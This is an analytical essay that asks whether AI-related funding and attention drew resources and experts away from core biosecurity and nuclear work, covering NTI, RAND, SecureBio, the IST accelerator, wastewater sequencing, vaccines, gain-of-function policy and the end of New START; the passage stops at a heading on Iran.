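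The warnings may be sincere, but a scientist whose project depends on a company's credits has a reason to be careful about criticizing that company's safeguards. Government and industry are also close in Britain. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) points out that Matt Clifford, who praised the new laboratory on behalf of Anthropic, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser.

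Britain has limited this danger by giving the job of testing AI models mainly to a separate body, the AI Security Institute, which received another £120 million of public money in the same package. The laboratory also has several partners, so it could move some of its work if one of them withdrew access. It would be more exposed if its detection software worked well with only one company's model.

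Attention can also fade, as it did after Ebola and COVID-19. How much this matters depends on what the money has bought by then. A tested vaccine design, a sequencing machine or a screening rule can outlast that attention, but a team of analysts usually can't. James McKeon, who runs nuclear grants at Carnegie, told Axios that success in nuclear policy "means long-term investment". The consortium limited its first grants to two years and raised the limit to three in its second call.

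Defenders of AI framing can answer that the alternative is usually no money at all. Politicians seldom pay for prevention between disasters, and AI at least gives them a reason to act before the next one. If biosecurity specialists refused to use the argument, people who know less about pathogens would use it for something less useful. Britain's surveillance money and the American screening policy support this reply well. The reply is much weaker for nuclear work, where AI has featured in the publicity but has not brought in anything close to the money that MacArthur withdrew.

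## How organizations and people made the move

Organizations that took up AI needed people who understood both AI and either pathogens or nuclear weapons. Some started a new program alongside their existing ones, some put AI and biology specialists on the same team, and one nonprofit began training nuclear experts in AI while they kept their jobs. Other specialists left for AI jobs on their own.

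Organizations use annual reports and staff pages partly to attract donors and recruits, so they announce new projects there and rarely mention ones that have stopped. Financial accounts and dated lists of projects and staff are better evidence of what an organization gave up, but few organizations publish them.

### Adding a program

In 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) launched FutureSafe, a program on AI and other new technologies, which NTI now presents alongside its nuclear and biological work. According to NTI's *Announcing FutureSafe*, the program studies AI's role in modernizing nuclear arsenals and encourages the development of AI tools that could detect secret weapons programs. To lead it, NTI hired Dimitri Kusnezov from the Department of Homeland Security. He is a nuclear physicist who had earlier worked on AI at the Department of Energy, so NTI gained someone who knew both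 subjects without taking a director away from its older programs.

NTI's annual reports *Securing the Future* (2024), *2024 Impact Report* (2025) and *Meeting the Moment* (2026) show what happened to the budget.

| Spending, in millions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological programs | 4.44 | 8.49 | 4.85 |
| Two nuclear programs | 5.39 | 5.71 | 6.84 |
| Strategic Initiatives | – | 0.95 | – |
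| Scientific and Technical Affairs | 0.32 | – | – |
| FutureSafe | – | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Everything, including administration and publicity | 18.92 | 25.97 | 23.19 |

FutureSafe accounted for less than 4% of NTI's spending in 2025, and it may have partly replaced the small science office of 2023. Between 2023 and 2025, spending rose about 9% in the biological programs and 27% in the nuclear ones. NTI's communications budget grew $1.4 million over the same period, more than FutureSafe's whole budget.

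NTI doesn't explain the jump in biological spending in 2024, but a likely cause is the launch that year of IBBIS, an organization in Geneva that now distributes NTI's free software for DNA synthesis screening. NTI also handed another nonprofit its Cyber-Nuclear Forum, where security staff from nuclear facilities exchange advice. Both projects continue elsewhere, and the reports mention no major program that NTI closed.

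The accounts probably understate the shift toward AI, because the biology team pays for its AI work, including an international forum on AI and biology and the outbreak exercise in Munich, from its own budget. If a quarter of the team's 2025 budget went to AI, only about $3.6 million was left for everything else. Core biological work could therefore have shrunk while the program grew.

NTI's staff lists also don't show who worked on FutureSafe. NTI named 21 people in its biological and nuclear programs at the end of 2023, and 22 a year later if Strategic Initiatives is included. It listed nobody under FutureSafe at the end of 2024, although the program had already spent half a million dollars. Some of that money may have paid for work by people in the older programs. The report for 2025, FutureSafe's first full year, has no staff list.

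The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security added AI to its work, though its April 2025 briefing paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, described the present risks as low. The center expected those risks to grow as AI became more capable. It asked Congress for standards for testing models and a way to decide which biological data should be open only to vetted users. It also wanted federal oversight of dual-use research to cover private companies, closing a gap in laboratory rules that existed long before chatbots.

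The *AIxBio* page on the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's website lists 2 items from late 2023, 14 from 2024, 7 from 2025 and 6 from the first half of 2026, a rough measure of the center's output. More than half of the 2024 items responded to requests or drafts from government bodies, so the peak partly reflects how often officials asked for advice. One 2026 paper is about genomic surveillance and doesn't have AI in its title, which suggests that some core work now appears under the AI heading.

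According to *Deliberate Biological Threats*, the center's other projects in November 2024 included a forum on the Biological Weapons Convention and a dialogue with India. Without yearly figures for staff, budget or other publications, outsiders can't tell whether the AI papers added to such work or partly replaced it.

### Mixed teams

RAND formed its Center on AI, Security, and Technology by merging a technology policy center with the Meselson Center, which focused on biosecurity. The merger probably took place in late 2025, since RAND's September 2025 workshop report, *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, still lists the technology policy center as an author.

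RAND therefore no longer has a separate biosecurity center, but it still works on much of the subject. Two of the new center's eight research areas are core biosecurity. One covers early detection, containment and physical protection during outbreaks, and the other covers "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. A third area covers AI and biology. RAND's *Staff* page lists separate heads for biological resilience and for AI and biology, so someone is responsible for defending the core biosecurity work. RAND has not published the center's staff total or budget, so the balance between the areas is unknown.

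A team that combines biosecurity or nuclear experts with AI specialists can answer questions that neither group could answer alone. For example, RAND and SecureBio's review of the Active Site notebooks needed people who understood both laboratory work and chatbots.

If the same small team of biologists tests AI models and researches outbreak detection, it will probably put off the detection research. A company about to release a model needs its biological tests finished by a certain date, while detection research seldom has such a deadline.

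SecureBio has reduced this problem by keeping two teams with separate funding. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that the AI team tripled in size during 2025, but they don't give the starting number, so this could mean growth from two people to six or from ten to thirty.

Besides the Virology Capabilities Test, the team wrote several unpublished tests, including one on human pathogens, and built others for AI agents that operate biological design tools. It also gave AI companies lists of dangerous topics to filter out of training data, and companies used these lists in building several leading models. Companies license the team's tests, and the team has contracts with the US government and the European Union. Because of this income, the team relies less on grants but more on the companies whose models it judges.

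SecureBio's detection team, which looks for new viruses by sequencing genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs, also grew. The grant record *SecureBio* lists $3.43 million for this work in February 2025, and SecureBio (2025) announced in November that the team was sampling wastewater at 31 sites in 19 cities and had hired new staff. Six of the eight posts on SecureBio's *Blog* from late October 2025 to early March 2026 were about detection.

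SecureBio's AI specialists also helped its detection team build a tool that sorts suspicious sequences and passes the most important ones to a human expert. SecureBio's core work therefore seems to have benefited from the arrival of AI, though the grant dedicated to that work probably helped more than the tool.

Filling new posts can take experts away from other employers. In late 2025, RAND advertised a fixed-term job for a biosecurity specialist to run the biological side of its AI testing, with a salary between $141,800 and $267,100. If RAND hired someone from a public health laboratory, the laboratory would lose an expert, but RAND's records would not show the loss.

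### Training nuclear specialists

The Institute for Security and Technology chose to teach people who would stay in their existing jobs. Its *Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* describes a program for mid-career professionals, funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The program's premise is that nuclear experts debate AI without having seen how developers build and test it.

The Institute for Security and Technology chose the first 26 members of the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator from more than 100 applicants and named them in *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026). During a week in the San Francisco Bay Area, participants use AI tools and meet the people who build them. They later apply what they learned in policy exercises.

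| Employer | Participants |
|---|---|
| US military and Defense Department | 8 |
| US departments of Energy, State and Homeland Security | 6 |
| US national laboratories, a nuclear weapons plant and a federally funded research institute | 6 |
| Nonprofits, a university and a grantmaker | 4 |
| NATO and the United Nations | 2 |

Twenty of the group's 26 members work for the US government or for institutions that depend on it. According to the institute, members brief generals on nuclear options, evaluate missile crews, run secure communication lines with other governments and develop ways to verify future treaties. They can use what they learn about AI without leaving those jobs.

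Little core work is lost. A week for 26 people adds up to about half a year of one person's work, plus whatever time the policy exercises take. But in a week, a missile officer may have time only to learn why software trained on simulated attacks could fail, not to test such software.

The program also does little to rebuild the independent groups that lost funding when MacArthur left the nuclear field. Only two participants came from policy nonprofits, and one of them, Patricia Jaworek of NTI, was already on its nuclear staff in 2023.

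The institute describes its participants as exactly the people who need to understand AI. That may be right, but people who compete for a place might well have learned about AI without the program. The institute could measure the program's effect by comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place, for example by asking both groups a year later to find the weak points in a proposed warning system.

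The institute has itself moved a long way toward AI. Seven of the 11 projects in the menu on its *2026 Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Cohort* page are about AI. It has also kept CATALINK, a project to build a communications system that leaders could rely on in a crisis, which would be just as useful without language models.

### People who changed jobs

A specialist who leaves for a full-time AI job spends as much time away from core work in six months as all 26 Accelerator participants together spent in their week. A full-time move is the most likely of these routes to deprive a field of its expertise, but it can also achieve things that a short course cannot.

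Chris McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia. He then worked for the national commission on AI and at the White House, and later on computer chip policy. His early suggestion of a nuclear pledge drew on his experience in both nuclear policy and technology, since a chip specialist would have been less likely to know which nuclear decisions mattered. Neither he nor Pranay Vaddi says in the ChinaTalk interview who took over his work on Russia, so it is unknown how much his departure hurt that work.

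Vaddi largely stayed in the nuclear field. He was senior director for arms control at the National Security Council and now has posts at Sandia National Laboratories and MIT. He says he "can't hang with Chris" in a conversation about what AI can do for nuclear policy, and he thinks the same is true of many nuclear experts who now work on AI.

But Vaddi could explain what AI would mean for war plans. For instance, if AI helped non-nuclear weapons find and destroy mobile missile launchers quickly, the United States might need fewer nuclear weapons for those targets. The two men's knowledge was more useful because only McGuire had moved into chips. If Vaddi had followed him, the government would have had two people who understood AI and one fewer who could run arms control policy.

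Steph Guerra's career shows that people also move for reasons unrelated to AI. She told RAND that she has a doctorate in cancer research and had held a federal job for about six months when COVID-19 arrived and drew her into biosecurity. She worked on biodefense at the White House, then on AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and now heads RAND's work on AI and biology.

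Her latest move diverted less effort from core work than her job title suggests. The RAND strategy she led covers much more than AI models, so she still uses her earlier experience.

Even accurate career summaries can be hard to interpret. Guerra says she built up the government's capacity to test AI models for security risks, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says she led strategic partnerships at the government's AI testing center. Both can be true, but neither description shows how much of the job required a biologist.

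Some people take up AI work while keeping a job in their original field. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists Allison Berke as a senior engineer at RAND's AI center and as director of a program against the spread of biological and chemical weapons at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. This arrangement keeps an expert working in the original field as long as the AI job doesn't gradually take over, but Berke's published biography doesn't say how she divides her time.

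Joan Rohlfing left NTI altogether in June 2025 to start a company with her son that uses AI to reduce nuclear risks. She had worked at NTI since its founding in 2001 and had been its president since 2010. NTI named a new president within months, but her successor could not immediately replace the contacts with foreign officials she had built over 24 years.

All of these people are prominent enough to have public biographies, and most have done well. Nobody has counted the less visible moves. Four of the 21 program staff whom NTI listed at the end of 2023 no longer appeared a year later, and NTI didn't say in its reports whether any of them went to work on AI.

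## Biosecurity problems that do not depend on AI

Core biosecurity work lost substantial funding and staff in 2025 and 2026, mainly because of US government cuts. *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky, 2026) reports that states and local communities have lost an estimated $11.4 billion in pandemic funds since January 2025. Congress kept the 2026 budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) roughly flat at $9.1 billion. But by May 2026 the agency had about 3,600 fewer staff than in late 2024, a drop of roughly 28%, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System*. An agency can struggle to spend its budget if it has lost the staff who manage its grants.

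AI played no visible part in these cuts, but it could still have drawn money or people away from smaller kinds of work that depend on private donors.

### Early detection

People infected with a virus shed its genetic material, often before they see a doctor, so a sewage sample can reveal an outbreak in a whole town. The CDC's National Wastewater Surveillance System mostly tests for pathogens chosen in advance. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) reports that the CDC expanded its capacity to detect measles to 630 sites covering 26% of the US population, and that 152 sites test for H5N1 bird flu.

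In April 2026, the society and 18 other organizations asked Congress for at least $120 million for the system. They wrote that it had run only on supplemental funds and would have no money after 30 September. Two months earlier, Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) was more optimistic. The two accounts differ on where the money came from, but fiscal year 2026 also ended on 30 September.

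Monitoring continued after that date, though it is unclear who now pays for the sampling. Truthout's *CDC Maps Are Downplaying the Current Surge in COVID-19 Infections* uses wastewater data for the week ending 21 November. It criticizes the CDC for raising its threshold for "high" COVID-19 activity by more than 75% between 2024 and 2026. At least 37 states would be in a higher category under the old thresholds. A health department that acts only when the map shows "high" would now act later, even if every site kept sampling.

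Tests for known pathogens can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), which became SecureBio's detection team, worries most about a "stealth" pathogen, such as a virus that resembles HIV but spreads faster. It could infect a large part of the population before doctors noticed anything unusual. Sequencing could find such a virus whether or not somebody had used AI to design it.

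The difficulty is that very little of the material in sewage comes from any one virus. In an invented example, the virus accounts for 1 in 100 million genetic fragments once 1% of a city has caught it, and a laboratory reads a billion fragments:

expected fragments from the virus = 1,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 10

When only 0.1% of the city has been infected, the laboratory can expect to find one fragment on average and has about a 37% chance of finding none. Detecting the outbreak that early with the same confidence takes ten times as much sequencing. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes a statistical model that estimates this relationship for real viruses.

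Lungfish (2026), a wastewater sequencing project, detected measles in two states before anyone reported a case to health authorities. That is good evidence that sequencing can provide early warning, but a cheaper test for measles might have found it too. rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* points out that the United States does not routinely use metagenomic sequencing for biosecurity. The Food and Drug Administration has not cleared any sequencing-based diagnostic either, which leaves hospitals with few ways to identify an unknown pathogen in a patient.

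Private money matters much more to the Nucleic Acid Observatory than to the CDC's system. The observatory lists Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, as its main funder.

### Protective equipment and clean air

Respirators and air cleaning work against almost any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has identified yet. If an infected person releases germs at a steady rate into a well-mixed room, the concentration settles at:

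germs per cubic metre = germs released per hour / (room volume × air changes per hour)

An air change here means replacing or cleaning a volume of air equal to the room's. Going from 2 to 12 air changes per hour cuts the concentration of germs to a sixth. If someone in that room also wears a respirator that stops 99% of the germs, they inhale one six-hundredth of the dose they would get at 2 air changes per hour without a respirator.

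Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC) could provide some of these air changes without fans. Older germicidal lamps emit light at a wavelength of 254 nanometres, which can hurt eyes and skin, so installers aim them at the upper part of a room. Far-UVC, at about 222 nanometres, barely gets past the outermost layer of skin and may be safe to shine on people. Researchers still need to determine how much long-term exposure is safe and how much ozone the lamps add to the air.

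There is also little evidence from ordinary buildings about simpler devices. CU Anschutz's *CU experts tapped for indoor air quality improvement initiative* describes a 2021 pilot in 20 Denver elementary schools, where portable air cleaners markedly reduced the particles people could breathe in. That reduction does not show whether fewer children got sick, which a school board would also want to know.

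Donors fund this work fairly generously. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in May 2026, made protective equipment and clean air one of its priorities. The fund has supported ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators for workers in critical infrastructure. Intercept's *Ending respiratory infections* announces a $500 million philanthropic effort to develop air cleaning technologies and broad-spectrum products that prevent infection. Its founders want to reduce ordinary respiratory disease, a goal unrelated to AI. They also say the burst of funding during COVID-19 did not last.

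### Vaccines, drugs and avian influenza

A vaccine against one pathogen may not protect against a close relative. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports that health specialists meeting in Kuala Lumpur in June 2026 faced a growing outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus that the licensed Ebola vaccines target. An attacker could also choose or design a strain that existing vaccines miss. Broad vaccines, and methods for making new ones quickly, would help against both natural outbreaks and attacks.

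H5N1 is the best-known natural candidate for the next pandemic. It has spread through birds on several continents and, since 2024, through American dairy herds. Each human infection gives it a chance to adapt to people. Pandora Report (2026) noted Australia's first detections in June.

The US government has turned away from mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can redesign quickly once they have a new virus's sequence. In May 2025 the health department cancelled a contract worth more than $700 million for Moderna to develop an mRNA vaccine against pandemic influenza, and that August it began winding down 22 other mRNA projects. Particle.news' *HHS and NIH Launch $500 Million Universal Vaccine Initiative Using Whole-Virus Approach* reports that the government moved $500 million from Project NextGen, a Biden-era pandemic program, to vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses, and hopes for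 approval by 2029. These vaccines could prove useful, especially if they protect against many strains, but manufacturers have to grow the virus first, which would slow the response to an emergency. The dispute was about mRNA, not AI, and private donors have far too little money to replace a federal program of this size.

### Laboratory accidents and the research policy of July 2026

A possible plague death in Russia revived worries about laboratory leaks in autumn 2026. A BMJ article summarized in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* concludes that leaks are not uncommon. In 2004, for example, researchers at a Beijing laboratory caught SARS and set off a small outbreak. Because the United States still has no general requirement to report laboratory infections, nobody knows how often they happen or which precautions prevent them. A reporting system would be cheap compared with vaccines,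 but would do little to stop a deliberate attack.

The government has put more effort into deciding which experiments to fund. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* summarizes a policy that the White House science office approved on 20 July 2026. The policy replaces the 2024 rules on dual-use research and prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research.

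The definition has two parts, which Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, sets out. The work must be capable of significant harm to society, and it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a pathogen or toxin more harmful
- disrupting immunity or weakening a vaccine
- making it resist drugs or evade detection
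- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct one

Earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. The new definition covers any pathogen but requires more judgement. Researchers and a review body at their institution identify projects that might qualify, weigh the risks and benefits and plan precautions. One independent board then serves all the federal agencies.

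The agencies had 90 days to set up the board and 120 days to publish guidance. Until they finish, projects that the National Institutes of Health paused in June 2025 stay suspended. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease specialists warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared. How much the policy harms preparedness will depend on how the board interprets "substantial risk", which could include or exclude research on how bird flu adapts to mammals.

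The board may also not last, because it exists only by executive policy and a later president could abolish it. Reason (2025) explained that biosafety advocates prefer oversight independent of the department that funds the research, but that this would take an act of Congress.

AI is a small part of the policy. The science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), and the government will keep funding research that uses AI. The policy could still make an AI-assisted attack harder, since a model cannot explain a published recipe for a more transmissible virus if nobody has created that virus.

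### Two agreements without working machinery

The Biological Weapons Convention nearly got inspectors in 2001, but the United States rejected the draft inspection protocol after six years of negotiations, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. The objection about cheats is hard to dismiss, since a vaccine plant that had made a weapon could clean its tanks before inspectors arrived.

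Member states of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 to find ways to strengthen the treaty, but it decides by consensus, so one government can block any agreement. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Software could search trade records and scientific papers for suspicious patterns, but inspectors would still need permission to enter a laboratory.

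Experts disagree about how urgent the threat from state weapons programs is. In an annotated bibliography from CGSR (2026), a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argue that better biotechnology does not automatically lead to new national weapons programs. In the same bibliography, Robert Kadlec argues that governments should treat the spread of high-containment laboratories and secretive state research as a security problem. Verification would help with the state programs that AI might strengthen, but not with a lone attacker.

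The WHO pandemic agreement is closer to completion. In May 2025, 124 countries voted for it, but they left its central bargain to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production of vaccines, tests and drugs available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it free. Without such a promise, a country that reports a new virus early may face travel bans and then be among the last to get the vaccine.

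Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, lists the issues that still divided them in September, including which pathogens the annex covers, what a country must do when it finds one, and which laboratories and databases take part. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is adopted.

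The United States, which provided about a fifth of WHO's resources, has left the organization, and Think Global Health puts the resulting shortfall at $2.5 billion. Neither problem has much to do with AI. The agreement would help after an AI-assisted attack, because vaccine makers need the sequence no matter where the virus came from. But AI does complicate one part of the agreement, because the annex depends on sharing sequences widely and fast, while the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants to restrict some biological data to vetted users.

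### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins, for instance, consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check could not attack it. It might then spread through soil and water and from host to host. The scientists thought nobody could build one for at least a decade and recommended that nobody try.

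Mirror bacteria have attracted attention quickly. GCBR Organization Updates lists explainers from WHO and the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers, commitments from the British government, and a joint statement by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and a Chinese arms control association that such organisms should never exist. Coefficient Giving named mirror bacteria in its 2026 call alongside viruses engineered with AI. This core problem has no natural constituency, yet it won money and diplomatic support in the same two years that AI was absorbing so much interest. AI might shorten the decade-long timeline, which gives scientists another reason to agree on limits now.

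### Whether AI displaced any of this work

| Work | Helps against an AI-assisted attack? | Main obstacle in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater tests for known pathogens | If the attacker uses one of them | Emergency money ran out |
| Metagenomic sequencing | Yes | No routine public program; low priority for its main donor |
| Respirators and air cleaning | Yes | Little buying between pandemics |
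| Far-UVC | Yes | Open safety questions; low priority for a major donor |
| Broad or fast vaccines | Yes | Federal retreat from mRNA |
| Measures specific to bird flu | Little | Federal cuts |
| Preventing laboratory accidents | Little | No general duty to report |
| Limits on high-risk research | Partly | Unfinished rules |
| Verifying the weapons convention | Against states | Disagreement among governments |
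| Pandemic agreement | Yes, after an outbreak | Dispute over the annex; American withdrawal |
| Mirror life | Partly | No obvious shortage |

Specialists mostly blame governments for the field's problems. Pandora Report (2025) attributes the gaps in American biodefense to political interference and downsizing, and participants at a CGSR workshop asked how the field could manage with "fewer resources and authorities". The funding figures support this view. Coefficient Giving expected to spend more than $100 million on biosecurity in 2026. If it had put all of that into AI, the loss to core work would have been around 1% of the $11.4 billion that states and localities lost.

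That comparison hides the areas where donors are almost the only funders. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a quick estimate from early 2024, put all private giving to biosecurity at about $1 billion a year, with roughly 4% going to catastrophic biological risks. It found hardly any philanthropic money for far-UVC or advanced protective equipment outside effective altruism. If the main donor stops funding such work, there may be no one to replace it.

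Coefficient Giving's call for proposals is the best evidence that this might be happening. AI safeguards were among its priorities, while it was "much less likely" to fund metagenomic detection, far-UVC, rapid diagnostics or broad countermeasures. But the fund did not say that AI was the reason these ranked lower, and it ranked respirators and air filters highly, which shows that it was not simply choosing AI over core work. It may think that protection against every airborne pathogen is a better use of money than detection. It also invited proposals to lobby governments for detection funding, which suggests that it sees detection partly as a public responsibility. Another group it supports, Blueprint Biosecurity, opened its own call for detection projects in summer 2026.

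Some evidence also supports the opposite claim, that AI has enlarged the whole field. A commenter on the 2024 estimate counted $191 million in biosecurity grants in Open Philanthropy's database up to that February. The fund now expects to spend $100 million in a single year, more than half that total, and Coefficient Giving's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum gives AI as a reason for urgency. If half of the $100 million went to AI, the remaining $50 million would exceed the roughly $40 million that all donors together gave to catastrophic biological risks in the 2024 estimate. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three, so this comparison suggests growth but does not prove it.

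Recruitment looks fairly balanced between AI and core biosecurity work. The July 2026 newsletter lists openings at 11 organizations. Four, including Google DeepMind, were hiring for work on AI, four for core work such as respirators and mirror life, and three for general or mixed posts. Training for newcomers leans further toward AI, which appears in the titles of three of the six fellowships. The newsletter is read mainly by people worried about catastrophic risks, so it cannot represent the field, and it doesn't show the thousands of jobs that disappeared from public health agencies.

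Specialists doing most of the work in the table do not have to choose between AI and other threats, because a respirator or a fast vaccine helps against both. The trade-off is greatest for laboratory accidents and for measures that help only against bird flu, because work on them does little about AI-assisted attacks. It is also large for metagenomic sequencing and far-UVC, which would help against such attacks but compete with AI safeguards for the same donor's money and, in the case of sequencing, for some of the same computational biologists.

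## Nuclear dangers that compete with AI for attention

The nuclear field also had urgent problems in late 2026 that AI did not cause. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. China was adding warheads, inspectors had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, and all nine nuclear-armed states had raised their spending.

### The end of New START

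The United States and Russia signed the New START treaty in 2010. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. The treaty also came with short-notice inspections, regular data exchanges and a joint commission that met at least twice a year to deal with problems, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*.

Much of this had already stopped when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts that inspections ended in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, though he promised to respect the limits. Russia stopped sharing data, and the United States then did the same.

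Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Trump's officials want a broader treaty that includes China and covers Russia's shorter-range weapons.

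In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" and would need long negotiations among experts (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks.

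### How inspectors count warheads

Inspection is a good example of core nuclear expertise. Satellite images can reveal the number of missile silos, but they cannot show how many warheads each missile carries. The missiles on American submarines, for instance, carry four or five warheads on average and have room for eight.

To count weapons under New START, each side first declared their numbers, locations and technical details. It also gave every missile, launcher and bomber a unique identifier and told the other side when it moved one, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. Conrad (2021), in *The last levee*, puts the number of messages at 2,000 to 3,000 a year.

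Inspectors then checked samples. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says each side could make 18 visits a year, 10 of them to bases with deployed weapons. The team named the base only after arriving in the country, which left the hosts little time to hide anything. The hosts told the team how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the team picked one missile to check.

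The hosts could drape covers over the warheads to protect their design, so the inspectors counted the covered shapes. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a neutron detector, because the plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons. The inspectors also checked the size of missiles with tape measures and accepted a difference of up to 3% from the declared size. Only the hosts could take photographs.

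One missile per visit sounds like very little, but the hosts could not know which one the team would choose. Suppose Russia had secretly put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, and American inspectors checked ten missiles at random in a year:

chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If only 2% of the missiles had extra warheads, the chance would be 18% in one year and 64% over five years. Cheating on that scale would also gain Russia much less.

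The calculation assumes that inspectors recognize a violation when they see one, which requires knowing the treaty's definitions, what each type of missile normally looks like and what the hosts are allowed to cover. Slides from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *New START Inspection & Escort 101* show that American inspectors took a treaty course and rehearsed at a US bomber base. A course can teach the rules fairly quickly, but people learn what an ordinary Russian base looks like by visiting many bases. Krepon writes in *The Waning of On-Site Inspections and Strategic Seychel* that the first American inspectors included former defense attachés and officers who had observed Soviet forces in East Germany. They already knew the language and the country.

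American teams used to get plenty of practice, carrying out 659 inspections in the 15 years of the earlier START treaty, or about 44 a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Delay*. That treaty expired in December 2009, and New START took effect 14 months later, when most of the experienced inspectors were probably still available. The present gap in inspections has lasted more than six years, so an officer who joined the inspection agency in 2021 has never inspected a Russian missile under the treaty.

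Two former directors of the agency's predecessor argued for extending New START in Defense One's *Don't Let On-Site Inspections Go Extinct* (2020). They called themselves part of a "dwindling breed" and warned that their expertise would be hard to rebuild. The treaty was extended, but the inspections did not resume.

### What happens without them

For three consecutive years, the State Department could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the New START warhead limit. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes the department's finding that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit by a small number during parts of 2024. That judgement came from satellites and other intelligence, so the United States can still learn a good deal without inspectors. But the margin of error matters more now that no treaty limits the number of warheads.

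The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its existing land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarine missiles. American planners who cannot inspect the missiles might therefore have to allow for anywhere from 1,550 to about 2,250 warheads, not counting extra bomber weapons. Russian planners have the same problem, since the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines within months. If each side plans for the other's higher number, both have a reason to add warheads.

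The federation suggests an agreement verified by satellites instead of inspectors. This could work for launchers and bombers, but it would leave the number of warheads on each missile uncertain. The federation also warns that cuts at the State Department, the National Nuclear Security Administration's nonproliferation office and the office that coordinates American intelligence have made the government less able to carry out a new treaty.

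### China's buildup

The Pentagon estimates that China has a little over 600 warheads, nearly three times as many as in 2020, and expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). China has never joined an agreement to limit its long-range nuclear weapons. Its disarmament ambassador said in February that China would not join negotiations "at this stage" and that the United States and Russia should make cuts first.

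A treaty among the United States, Russia and China would be hard to design even if China agreed to talk. A common limit of 1,550 warheads would let China more than double its arsenal, while a freeze at present levels would keep its arsenal permanently smaller than the other two. Inspections would also be riskier for China, because a small arsenal depends more on secrecy to survive an attack. The Federation of American Scientists adds that it is unclear what the United States would offer in return. It could offer to limit Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, which would partly operate from space.

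### Iran and possible new nuclear states

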